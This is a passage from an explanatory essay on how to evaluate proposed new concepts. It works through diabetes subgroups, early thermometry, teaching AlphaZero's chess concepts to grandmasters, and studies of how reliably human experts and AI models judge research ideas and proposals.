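| Response to metformin (variation explained) | 15% | 35%, from four measures |
| Response to sulfonylureas (variation explained) | 20% | 33%, from the same four |
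| Response to thiazolidinediones (variation explained) | 17% | 32%, from the same four |

The four measures were sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c. Dennis and colleagues used the ADOPT results to predict the best drug for each patient in RECORD, first from the subgroups and then from the four measures. With the subgroup predictions, patients who happened to have received the drug predicted to be best for them had an HbA1c 1.8 mmol/mol lower over three years than the other patients. With predictions from the four measures, the difference was 3.9 mmol/mol.

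The kidney result is weaker evidence against the subgroups than it seems, because kidney function at the start is an obvious predictor of kidney disease, and both trials had excluded people whose kidneys were already impaired. The drug comparison is fairer, since Ahlqvist and colleagues had used the same four measures to form the subgroups. Grouping patients discards the differences between them, so a doctor who knows only a patient's subgroup can't tell whether their BMI is 31 or 40.

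### The diabetes subgroups in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence for the subgroups comes from *Comorbidities and mortality in subgroups of adults with diabetes* (Asplund, Thangam and colleagues, 2026), which followed 19,076 Swedish patients for up to 14 years. Compared with mild age-related diabetes, the risk of kidney failure was 3.4 times as high in the insulin-resistant subgroup and 2.9 times as high in the insulin-deficient one. Death rates in these two and in the obesity-related subgroup were 44% to 52% higher after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, BMI, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Knowing a patient's subgroup clearly helps predict their outcomes. But the researchers didn't adjust for HbA1c or kidney function at diagnosis, so the result doesn't answer Dennis and colleagues' objection.

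It is less certain that the four subgroups of type 2 diabetes are separate kinds. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026), a review that Dennis co-wrote, cites a count of 43 replication studies. In 25 of them, the researchers either reused the Swedish group centres or told the program to find exactly four groups, so they could hardly have found a different number. Only seven of the other 18 found the same four groups, although some of the 18 lacked one of the original measurements.

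The review also describes a simulation that is more worrying for anyone who relies on replication. Researchers created virtual patients with no subgroups, but with the same correlations between measurements as real patients. The clustering program still produced the four familiar subgroups. Researchers could therefore find the same four subgroups in country after country because BMI, age and blood sugar are related in similar ways everywhere. The result doesn't prove that the subgroups are unreal, especially as the correlations came from people who had had diabetes for years and also had heart disease.

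Some patients are also hard to place. Mori and colleagues describe two otherwise identical women who fall into different subgroups because one has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5. In a German study, almost a quarter of patients changed subgroup within five years. *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) found that the two severe subgroups without the antibody were stable across patients and methods, but the mild ones overlapped. This fits the general finding that clustering methods give the most similar results for groups that are far apart.

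The only trial designed to test whether the subgroups respond differently to treatment gave two newer drugs to 126 insulin-deficient and 113 insulin-resistant patients. The same drug worked better in both subgroups. But the trial lasted only six months, and its entry rules excluded many of the patients who would have differed most. Doctors don't yet use the subgroups in routine care. One reason is that clinics rarely measure fasting insulin, as *Subtypes of newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and risk of complications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

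Whether to use the subgroups therefore depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a drug for a patient should use a few routine measurements, which were better for this than the subgroups, even though Ahlqvist and colleagues had shown that the subgroups were stable, replicable and related to serious outcomes. A researcher looking for causes has more reason to keep the subgroups, particularly the insulin-resistant one, which differs from the others in its genetics and in liver fat. An evaluator can learn from this case to compare any new category with the measurements used to define it.

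### Checking thermometers before anyone had defined temperature

Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer as an example of a measure that became better than the standard people first judged it by, their own sense of hot and cold. The philosopher Hasok Chang examined this history in detail in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Early thermometer makers couldn't tell which liquid to use. They marked the level of the liquid in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into equal parts. This works only if the liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check that, they needed to know the true temperature at each point, which required a thermometer they already knew to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes reproduce his comparison of three liquids:

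| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers calibrated them at those points, and they disagree everywhere else. Deciding that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature, or choosing one liquid as the standard, would not have shown whether any of the thermometers was right.

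In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, because each kind of glass expanded differently. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature in terms of heat and work, without referring to any particular substance. Physicists used gas thermometers to approximate his scale, and used the theory to correct the thermometers.

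Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. An episode of The HPS Podcast with Chang describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct the starting point. An evaluator could assess a new category of patients the same way, first using doctors' rough impressions to decide which blood tests are relevant, then using the blood tests to find where the impressions were wrong.

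The process could settle on an error that the measures share. Early intelligence tests may be an example. According to Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists first valued the Binet test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. Later, when a child with a high score did badly in class, they trusted the test and looked for another explanation. If the teachers had mistaken good manners for intelligence, psychologists might have chosen questions that well-mannered children answered better, and then used the test to overrule any teacher who disagreed.

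Chang accepts that iteration is not guaranteed to reach the truth. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* indicates that he offers it as an account of progress, not as a way of justifying beliefs. We can judge whether a new standard improves on the old one by asking whether it is more precise, is more consistent and explains more. He also recommends keeping several approaches alive, since a rival may expose a mistake that users of the dominant one have all missed.

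A set of measures can become more precise and consistent while keeping the same mistake. Regnault discovered this problem with mercury thermometers only because their makers had used different kinds of glass. An evaluator who checks a category with several measures should find out what they have in common, such as a laboratory, a group of patients or a set of training data, and add a measure that doesn't share it.

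## Testing whether people and other models can learn the concept

Another way to check a concept is to teach it. A concept is teachable if a learner who lacked it does better on unseen cases after the lesson. The cases have to be unseen because a learner can memorize the answers in a lesson without acquiring the concept.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind, described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for new concepts inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

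### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses a move by examining many possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in one layer of its neural network, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers the layer produces for a position.

To find the weights, they compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the list of numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ the list after *t* moves of a worse one. If a plan works by increasing something, such as the activity of the pieces, the weights *v* should satisfy

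*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

Suppose each list had only three numbers, and at some step the preferred line gave (5, 2, 7) and the worse line gave (1, 2, 9). The weights (1, 0, 0) meet the condition because 5 is more than 1, but (0, 0, 1) do not, because 7 is less than 9. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Usually, many sets of weights meet all the conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …. This tends to produce a sparse solution, in which most weights are zero. They wanted a sparse solution because they define a concept as a *unit* of knowledge, with nothing irrelevant in it.

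The researchers also tried to search where new concepts were likely. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it should score about 61% against the weaker one. They then chose layers in which AlphaZero's games showed more variety than grandmasters' games. In layer 19, for example, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857.

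Later work on a different chess model supports looking in the deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. But a human concept that is hard to read from a layer may still be there in another form.

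### Teaching a weaker version of the program

The search produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ones and some that applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues taught them to an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. Before this teaching, the student network could play chess, but on positions that illustrated a concept it chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time.

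They randomly split these positions into a training set and a test set. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's moves on the training set, then counted how often it chose AlphaZero's move on the test set. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any student might improve by imitating a stronger player.

The student that studied the concept's positions improved much more on the test set. After 50 passes through a small number of positions, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. It also improved more on random positions, so part of its advantage may have come from studying positions that were more instructive in general, regardless of the concept.

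This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper links that figure to the rule for choosing a student, so the removed candidates may include concepts for which no student was ignorant enough, as well as any that a student failed to learn.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from a limited number of basic patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games:

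novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns.

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of patterns they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both stages.

A positive score shows that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than the human games do. A grandmaster could still have known the concept but rarely had the chance to play it.

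### Teaching four grandmasters

The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles to use in the first test and which to use in the last. They didn't name or define the concepts for the players, and each player studied different ones.

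| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total (derived) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper reports a 6-percentage-point gain for player 4, which would fit 7 of 16 (44%) rather than 7 of 15 (47%), so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

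In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which later let White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

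Schut and colleagues struggled to say what the puzzles for this concept had in common. They describe it roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, which is not a new idea in chess. The players were surprised by how AlphaZero combined familiar ideas and by the positions in which it did so. An evaluator could reasonably call the result either a new concept or a new use of old ones.

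The evidence that the players learned is encouraging but weak. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error would be at least 0.3 for results with that average and split.

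Practice could also explain some of the gain. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, a player might start to distrust natural moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level always look for surprising moves. They could have tested it by giving some players random positions to study, as they did with the student network. Without that comparison, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts.

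### Scoring learners without using the concept

People can learn astrology. After a short course, a student could assign star signs to strangers from their birthdays and describe the character astrologers associate with each sign. The student would agree with the teacher on new cases, so astrology would pass any test that counts only this agreement. To find out whether star signs are useful, an evaluator would have to score how well the student uses them to predict something outside astrology, such as which drivers will have an accident next year.

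The same objection applies to the AlphaZero study, because the concepts, the puzzles and the correct answers all came from AlphaZero. A grandmaster or the student network would have got no credit for finding a different move that was equally good, and would have scored a point for copying one of AlphaZero's bad habits.

In chess this matters less than it would elsewhere. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its moves are usually good, and anyone who doubts one can play out the position and see who wins. The researchers could have asked the grandmasters to play out positions against a strong opponent before and after the lesson. Chess also has a long written record that helps show what people already know, and players are used to learning from puzzles. Someone evaluating a new category of patients has none of these advantages, and may wait years to find out what happens to them.

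King describes a stricter test for science. Scientists who have learned a concept from an AI system should be able to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. The idea goes back to Donald Michie, who in 1988 called machine learning "ultra-strong" if it also improved people's performance.

To test the concept of "stranded" food from the family diaries, an evaluator could give one group of volunteers diaries with the stranded items marked, and another group the same diaries with random items marked. Both groups would predict what new families will throw away. If the first group gets 70% right and the second 60%, the difference is evidence for the concept, and scoring the answers doesn't depend on the concept itself. A third group, given the diaries with surplus food marked, would show whether the new concept helps more than the familiar one.

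### Teaching machine discoveries outside chess

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human Go players improved after programs such as AlphaGo began to play better than people. This is real-world evidence of learning, but players also gained strong programs to train with, so new ideas may not have been the only cause.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 1,155 people. Each player made ten moves through a network whose links added or subtracted points. A player who always avoided losses could collect up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. But a player who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and finish with up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). A program discovered this strategy by training on 1,000 networks.

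The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, each person chose a player from the previous generation, watched that player's moves, then solved new networks. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs.

In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that discovery. In nine of the 15 groups with programs, people used the strategy in every later generation, including the last, whose members had learned only from other people. The other six groups lost it. Depending on the generation, about 30% to 50% of the people in the groups with programs also described the strategy in writing.

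This is better evidence of learning than the chess study provides. The comparison groups also practised and watched other players, so neither activity can explain the difference. The score was the number of points collected, not agreement with the program. But accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is a familiar idea, even if hardly anyone thought of it here. The experiment shows that people can learn a strategy they would probably have missed, but it doesn't test whether they can learn a concept they lacked.

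A second experiment shows how much depends on the lesson. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

effect = average score with the explanation − average score after studying alone.

The researchers taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four provides one bit of information, and a test that divides them one and seven provides about 0.54 bits. They scored each choice by the information it provided relative to the best test available, so the scoring didn't depend on the explanation.

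Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied alone, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did about equally well on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Among the 56 people who did best on their first attempt, the experts' explanations improved scores on the circuits, while the models' explanations did not. This finding is exploratory and needs confirmation, and the models date from early 2025 or before. AI judges had preferred explanations like the models' to simple templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments.

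Dividing the possibilities in half is a sound strategy even if a particular explanation of it doesn't help anyone use it. An evaluator who had tried only the models' explanations might have concluded that the strategy was useless or too hard to learn.

### Concepts that people cannot learn

A lesson can make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people strategies that a program had learned for a disguised version of noughts and crosses. A short strategy that was easy to carry out helped, but people given one that was too complicated did worse than people who had studied alone.

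Adding a concept can make a strategy easier by saving work. In noughts and crosses, a "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. With this concept, a player can look for a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, instead of doing a long search through possible replies. The opponent can block only one pair.

Before an evaluator decides that nobody can learn a concept, it is worth teaching it another way. Examples may work where a definition fails, or the reverse. King cites a 2018 study in which people couldn't work out a concept from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition written by a program. The choice of learner matters too. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only experts could learn AlphaZero's concepts.

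People may still be unable to learn some concepts. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. They also cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Biologists have good reason to trust AlphaFold even without being able to learn what it has learned, because they can compare its predictions with shapes measured in a laboratory.

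An evaluator can treat any concept that people can't learn in this way. If a model uses an unnamed variable to predict which bridges will need repairs, engineers can check the predictions, test whether the model does worse without the variable, and try to teach the variable to a second model. Teaching is a better test if the second model has a different design and different training data. AlphaZero's student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it may have learned easily because the two networks were so similar.

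People may also be able to learn a simpler version of the concept. Suppose 100 bridges need repairs, and engineers find 60 of them with their current checklist, 90 with the variable, and 84 with a rule based on age, traffic and exposure to salt, all with the same number of false alarms. The rule achieves 80% of the variable's improvement over the checklist (24 of 30 bridges) in a form that engineers can understand and criticize. For the other six, they have to rely on the variable's record, which is weak evidence of how well it will work on a kind of bridge that the model has never encountered.

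## How reliable human and AI judges are

The quickest way to check a concept is to ask an expert or a language model whether it is any good. They can answer in minutes, while teaching the concept to volunteers can take months. Researchers have tested how reliable such opinions are mostly for research ideas, such as hypotheses and proposals, and seldom for concepts. Experiments can refute a hypothesis but not a concept, so their results are only a rough guide to how well people and models judge concepts.

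### What people attend to when they rate a concept

Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021, *Concept Appraisal*) asked people to rate familiar concepts, such as kinds of plant and animal, on eight scales. Three scales were about the rater: how much they knew about the category, how sure they were that their beliefs about it were true, and how well they could explain it to others. Four were about the category: whether a property of one member would probably apply to the others, how much you could infer from knowing something belonged to it, how much there was to learn about it, and whether it had experts worth deferring to. The last was about whether people who used the word were likely to understand each other.

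Four of the eight scales largely measured how well people believed they understood the concept. This puts new concepts at a disadvantage, because nobody understands them well yet. A low rating for an unnamed variable may mean only that the rater finds it unfamiliar.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Thorne and colleagues mention the "guru effect", in which people assume that an obscure remark by someone of high status must be deep. People might make the same assumption about an obscure category proposed by an AI system that has proved famous theorems. An evaluator can reduce both problems by asking judges separately how well they understand the concept and what they could predict with it.

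### Scientists rating AI hypotheses

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI ideas covered hypotheses. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the scientific puzzles behind 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and invited their authors to rate the models' hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each set covered a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

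The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. Across all the hypotheses, the probability rating affected willingness about two and a half times as much as the novelty rating did.

This may be partly good judgment, since the authors had already done the research and had some reason to think that an idea close to theirs would work. But a new concept may look unlike anything in the judge's own papers, and the same habit would then count against it.

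Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower on the other three scales. They may have had more projects of their own. Everyone surveyed knew the hypotheses came from AI, so the survey can't show whether they would have been as reluctant if a colleague had suggested the same ideas.

### Engineers rating AI concepts

In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to derive new concepts from 450 technical terms in communications, electromagnetics and AI. The models produced 32,400 concepts. Eight members of the research team rated a sample of 360 for novelty, plausibility and usefulness as a source of further ideas, on scales from 1 to 5. Three of them rated each concept without knowing how the models had produced it, which gave 1,080 judgments.

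| Average ratings | Concepts | Share of the 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and plausibility both at least 4 | 17 | 4.7% |
| Novelty at least 4, plausibility below 4 | 64 | 17.8% |
| Novelty below 4 | 279 | 77.5% |

The paper describes the 4.7% as a share of the highly novel concepts, but it is a share of all 360. Of the 81 highly novel concepts, 17 (21%) were also plausible. Raising the plausibility threshold to 4.5 leaves only six.

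One concept that passed was "Neural MIMO Networks". MIMO is a way of sending several radio signals at once through an array of antennas, and the concept treats the layers of a neural network like such an array. "Quantum Entanglement Communication Codes" failed, with 5 for novelty but 1 for plausibility because it requires information to travel faster than light.

The raters could reject the second concept because it contradicts known physics. The first has no such contradiction, but a high plausibility rating doesn't show that engineers would find it useful. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can reject nonsense than that they can recognize a good concept. All the raters also co-wrote the paper, so independent engineers might have judged plausibility differently.

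### Experts and models judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged them. Four judges scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

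The researchers didn't agree much at first. The table shows how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the first pair's discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50%. Discussion helped only when the researcher was strongly confident, and overall agreement fell slightly. Baig and colleagues therefore built their benchmark from the 92 pairs with strongly confident judgments and scores that differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen labels an estimated 77% of the time.

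The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051,

so the 95% range is about 50% to 70%, which only just excludes guessing. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs involve only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models. If all 19 had consistent preferences that were unrelated to the researchers' and to each other's, the best of them could be expected to score close to 60% by luck.

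Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. The lowest scored about 41%, and on 92 pairs, a score would have to be under about 40% to show with confidence that a model tended to pick the proposals experts disliked.

The human figure of 77% also has a range, about 68% to 86%, so the gap between researchers and models is probably real. But the gap is only in how well they predict opinions. Each label came from one researcher, and the benchmark didn't test whether the preferred proposals led to better research. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion.

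Models do much better when they can judge ideas by running experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Opus 5.5, could match the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing power for experiments. On TASTE, models had to predict expert preferences without seeing any results, so their poor scores there don't show that they are bad at research in general.

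### Why AI judges find almost everything new

Bao and colleagues also asked three AI models to rate the hypotheses, using the same instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any scale, so the two sets of ratings shared at most about 12% of their variation. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

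Two of the models also favoured the AI hypotheses. On a scale from 1 to 9 for novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support such a difference.

Studies of other research ideas have found the same tendency. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) report that AI judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. According to *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models tend to avoid the verdict "not novel" and look for something new in an idea even when it contains nothing new.

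The wording of the question affects the answer too. When Yan and colleagues asked a model whether each concept followed coherently from the original term, average scores were above 4.3 out of 5. When they asked it to look for violations of theory, the averages were between 2.5 and 3.0. The mean of the two scores correlated fairly well with the human plausibility ratings, at 0.60. In Bao and colleagues' survey, too, models came closest to the scientists on probability. An evaluator therefore has more reason to ask an AI judge to look for contradictions than to ask it whether a concept is new.

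### Correcting agreement for chance

Judges who approve almost everything will often agree with each other by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two generous judges and two strict ones each decide which of 100 proposed concepts are worth keeping.

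| | Generous pair | Strict pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first judge keeps | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second judge keeps | 8 | 8 |
| Both reject | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | **0.11** | **0.68** |

Each generous judge keeps 90 concepts. If they chose at random, they would both keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance alone. They actually agree on 84%, which is hardly better. The strict judges also agree on 84%, but much less of that agreement would be expected by chance.

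In TASTE, chance agreement is 50% because judges choose the better of two proposals. The estimated 77% agreement for humans corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, and Fable 5's 60% to 0.20. The researchers' 53% before filtering and discussion corresponds to only 0.06.

Kappa is unstable when nearly every verdict is the same. If the generous judges still kept 90 concepts each but agreed on two more rejections, their kappa would triple to 0.33. An evaluator measuring agreement should therefore give judges a mixture of good and bad concepts.

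### What agreement leaves out

Two astrologers who assign star signs to the same birthdays will have a kappa of 1, but this doesn't make star signs an adequate way to classify people.

Judges of a new concept can share errors if they trained in the same department, read the same papers or, for AI judges, come from the same base model. Suppose each of three judges has a 20% chance of approving a useless concept. If their errors are independent, all three will approve it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same error together, all three will approve it 20% of the time, and the second and third judges will add no information.

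A model can also learn to agree with experts without learning anything about the subject. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of biology pairs, it correctly picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel, which shows that the scientists' taste has patterns a model can copy. The model will copy their mistakes too. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but the tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the model judges better than a reviewer. Bao and colleagues expect such a model to need recalibration as fields change, and a successful new concept can change a field.

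### Hiding the source and fixing the criteria

Judges who don't know which concepts came from an AI system can't favour or punish them for it. Yan and colleagues' raters worked blind and Bao and colleagues' scientists didn't, but neither study compared blind and open ratings of the same ideas, so they don't show how much blinding helps. Still, blinding takes little effort. Someone should first rewrite all the definitions in one style, because a judge might recognize a language model's prose.

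Blinding works best when judges compare the new concept with an existing rival. When Bao and colleagues asked AI judges to compare two hypotheses, the judges agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, more often than when they scored each hypothesis separately. Comparison can also strengthen a bias, as it did in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study, where it increased the models' preference for AI-written questions. Reversing the order of two proposals in TASTE changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) notes that earlier studies found AI judges sensitive to order and to cues of authority. An evaluator should show each pair in both orders and ignore any verdict that changes with the order.

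The evidence that fixing criteria in advance helps is more direct. In one comparison in TASTE, all five models improved when given the researchers' scoring guide, by 1 to 15 percentage points. Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60%. Fixed criteria help people too, since about a fifth of the researchers' disagreements were over how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, which an evaluator can decide beforehand. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that AI judges often missed that a question was too narrow unless they were required to check for it.

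Models don't always follow the criteria they are given. The TASTE guide told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues deleted that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. It may be safer to remove irrelevant information than to tell a model to ignore it.

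### Choosing judges from different traditions

Judges with different training are less likely to make the same mistake. For a new category of patients, an evaluator might ask a kidney specialist, a statistician and a doctor who doubts that the existing categories are real. The evidence that varied training helps is mostly indirect. TASTE's ten researchers came from two organizations, and Baig and colleagues warn that these researchers' views may not represent the field.

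Choosing AI judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they have different biases. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini come from companies in different countries, yet both rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones.

A varied group of judges will disagree more, and averaging their scores would lose some of what they know. In TASTE, 23% of the disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and another 17% because somebody had misread the proposal. An evaluator can resolve a misreading by having the proposal read again, and can test the facts in dispute.

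### Planting nonsense and good concepts

An evaluator can test judges by including items whose quality is already known. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* to test the novelty checks that automated research systems run before pursuing an idea. These checks judged research proposals rather than concepts.

The researchers had a model rewrite each of 95 published papers as four proposals disguised to look new. They hid each original among up to 19 other papers. A good check should reject the disguised proposal and name the original. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that were not in any paper in the reference collection but that people later published at least in part. A good check should accept these ideas.

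Of the seven existing checks the researchers tested, those that rejected the most disguised copies also tended to reject the most ideas that people later published. Their own check, ClaimNov, compares each claim in a proposal with claims in earlier papers. It rejected 367 of the 380 disguised copies (97%) and 1.5% of the later-published ideas. Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives a score of about 95 points. A judge who rejected everything or accepted everything would score 0.

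This test was easier than a real search because the original was always among about 20 papers, rather than millions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote both the disguises and the ideas and gave ClaimNov's final verdict, so the test had some of the shared-model problem it might have helped to detect. Spotting a copy is also a narrower skill than recognizing a good concept.

The same method would work for concepts. The planted nonsense could include something like the faster-than-light codes, and the planted good concepts could come from a distant field under invented names. A judge who approves 18 of 20 good concepts and 15 of 20 nonsensical ones is only 1.2 times as likely to approve a good concept as a nonsensical one (90% against 75%), so their approval of a new concept is very weak evidence that it is good. Tests on historical cases apply the same method to concepts whose later success is on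 record.

### Asking for written reasons

Long explanations are not a sign of good judgment. *Is this Idea Novel?* found that models often wrote longer justifications with more arguments than human reviewers did, but rarely judged that an idea wasn't novel.

Reasons are more useful for finding out what a judge paid attention to. By reading models' justifications, Baig and colleagues found that models with example ratings often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. They also found that the prompting question drove 42% of the models' predictions when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they didn't. Accuracy scores alone wouldn't have revealed this. But a written reason may not be the real one, so an evaluator should test it as Baig and colleagues did, by removing the suspected influence and checking whether the verdicts change.

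A judge's reasons are most helpful when someone else can check them. When ClaimNov rejected a disguised paper, it had to name the earlier work, and it named the right paper in 366 of 367 cases. A judge who rejects a new concept could likewise be required to name an existing concept that does the same job, or a case that the new one misclassifies. A judge who approves it could be required to state a prediction that the old vocabulary would have missed.

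## Weighing the checks and reaching a verdict

By this stage an evaluator may have a translation that predicts the proposer's answers, two measures that roughly agree, some volunteers who did slightly better after a lesson, and a divided panel of judges. To reach a verdict from these results, the evaluator needs to know how often an adequate concept would produce each result and how often a useless concept would.

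### Trying a check on candidates whose quality is known

A category can give perfect predictions without being informative. For example, a forecaster who puts every day in the category "day" can predict with certainty that tomorrow will be one. Scientists often describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and one common test of the shorter description, called closure, is whether it predicts its own future. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied this test to a description that replaces every state of a system with zero. The description passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems, because zero is always followed by zero, and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. It failed on all 129 in a second test, which measured whether it preserved quantities chosen beforehand.

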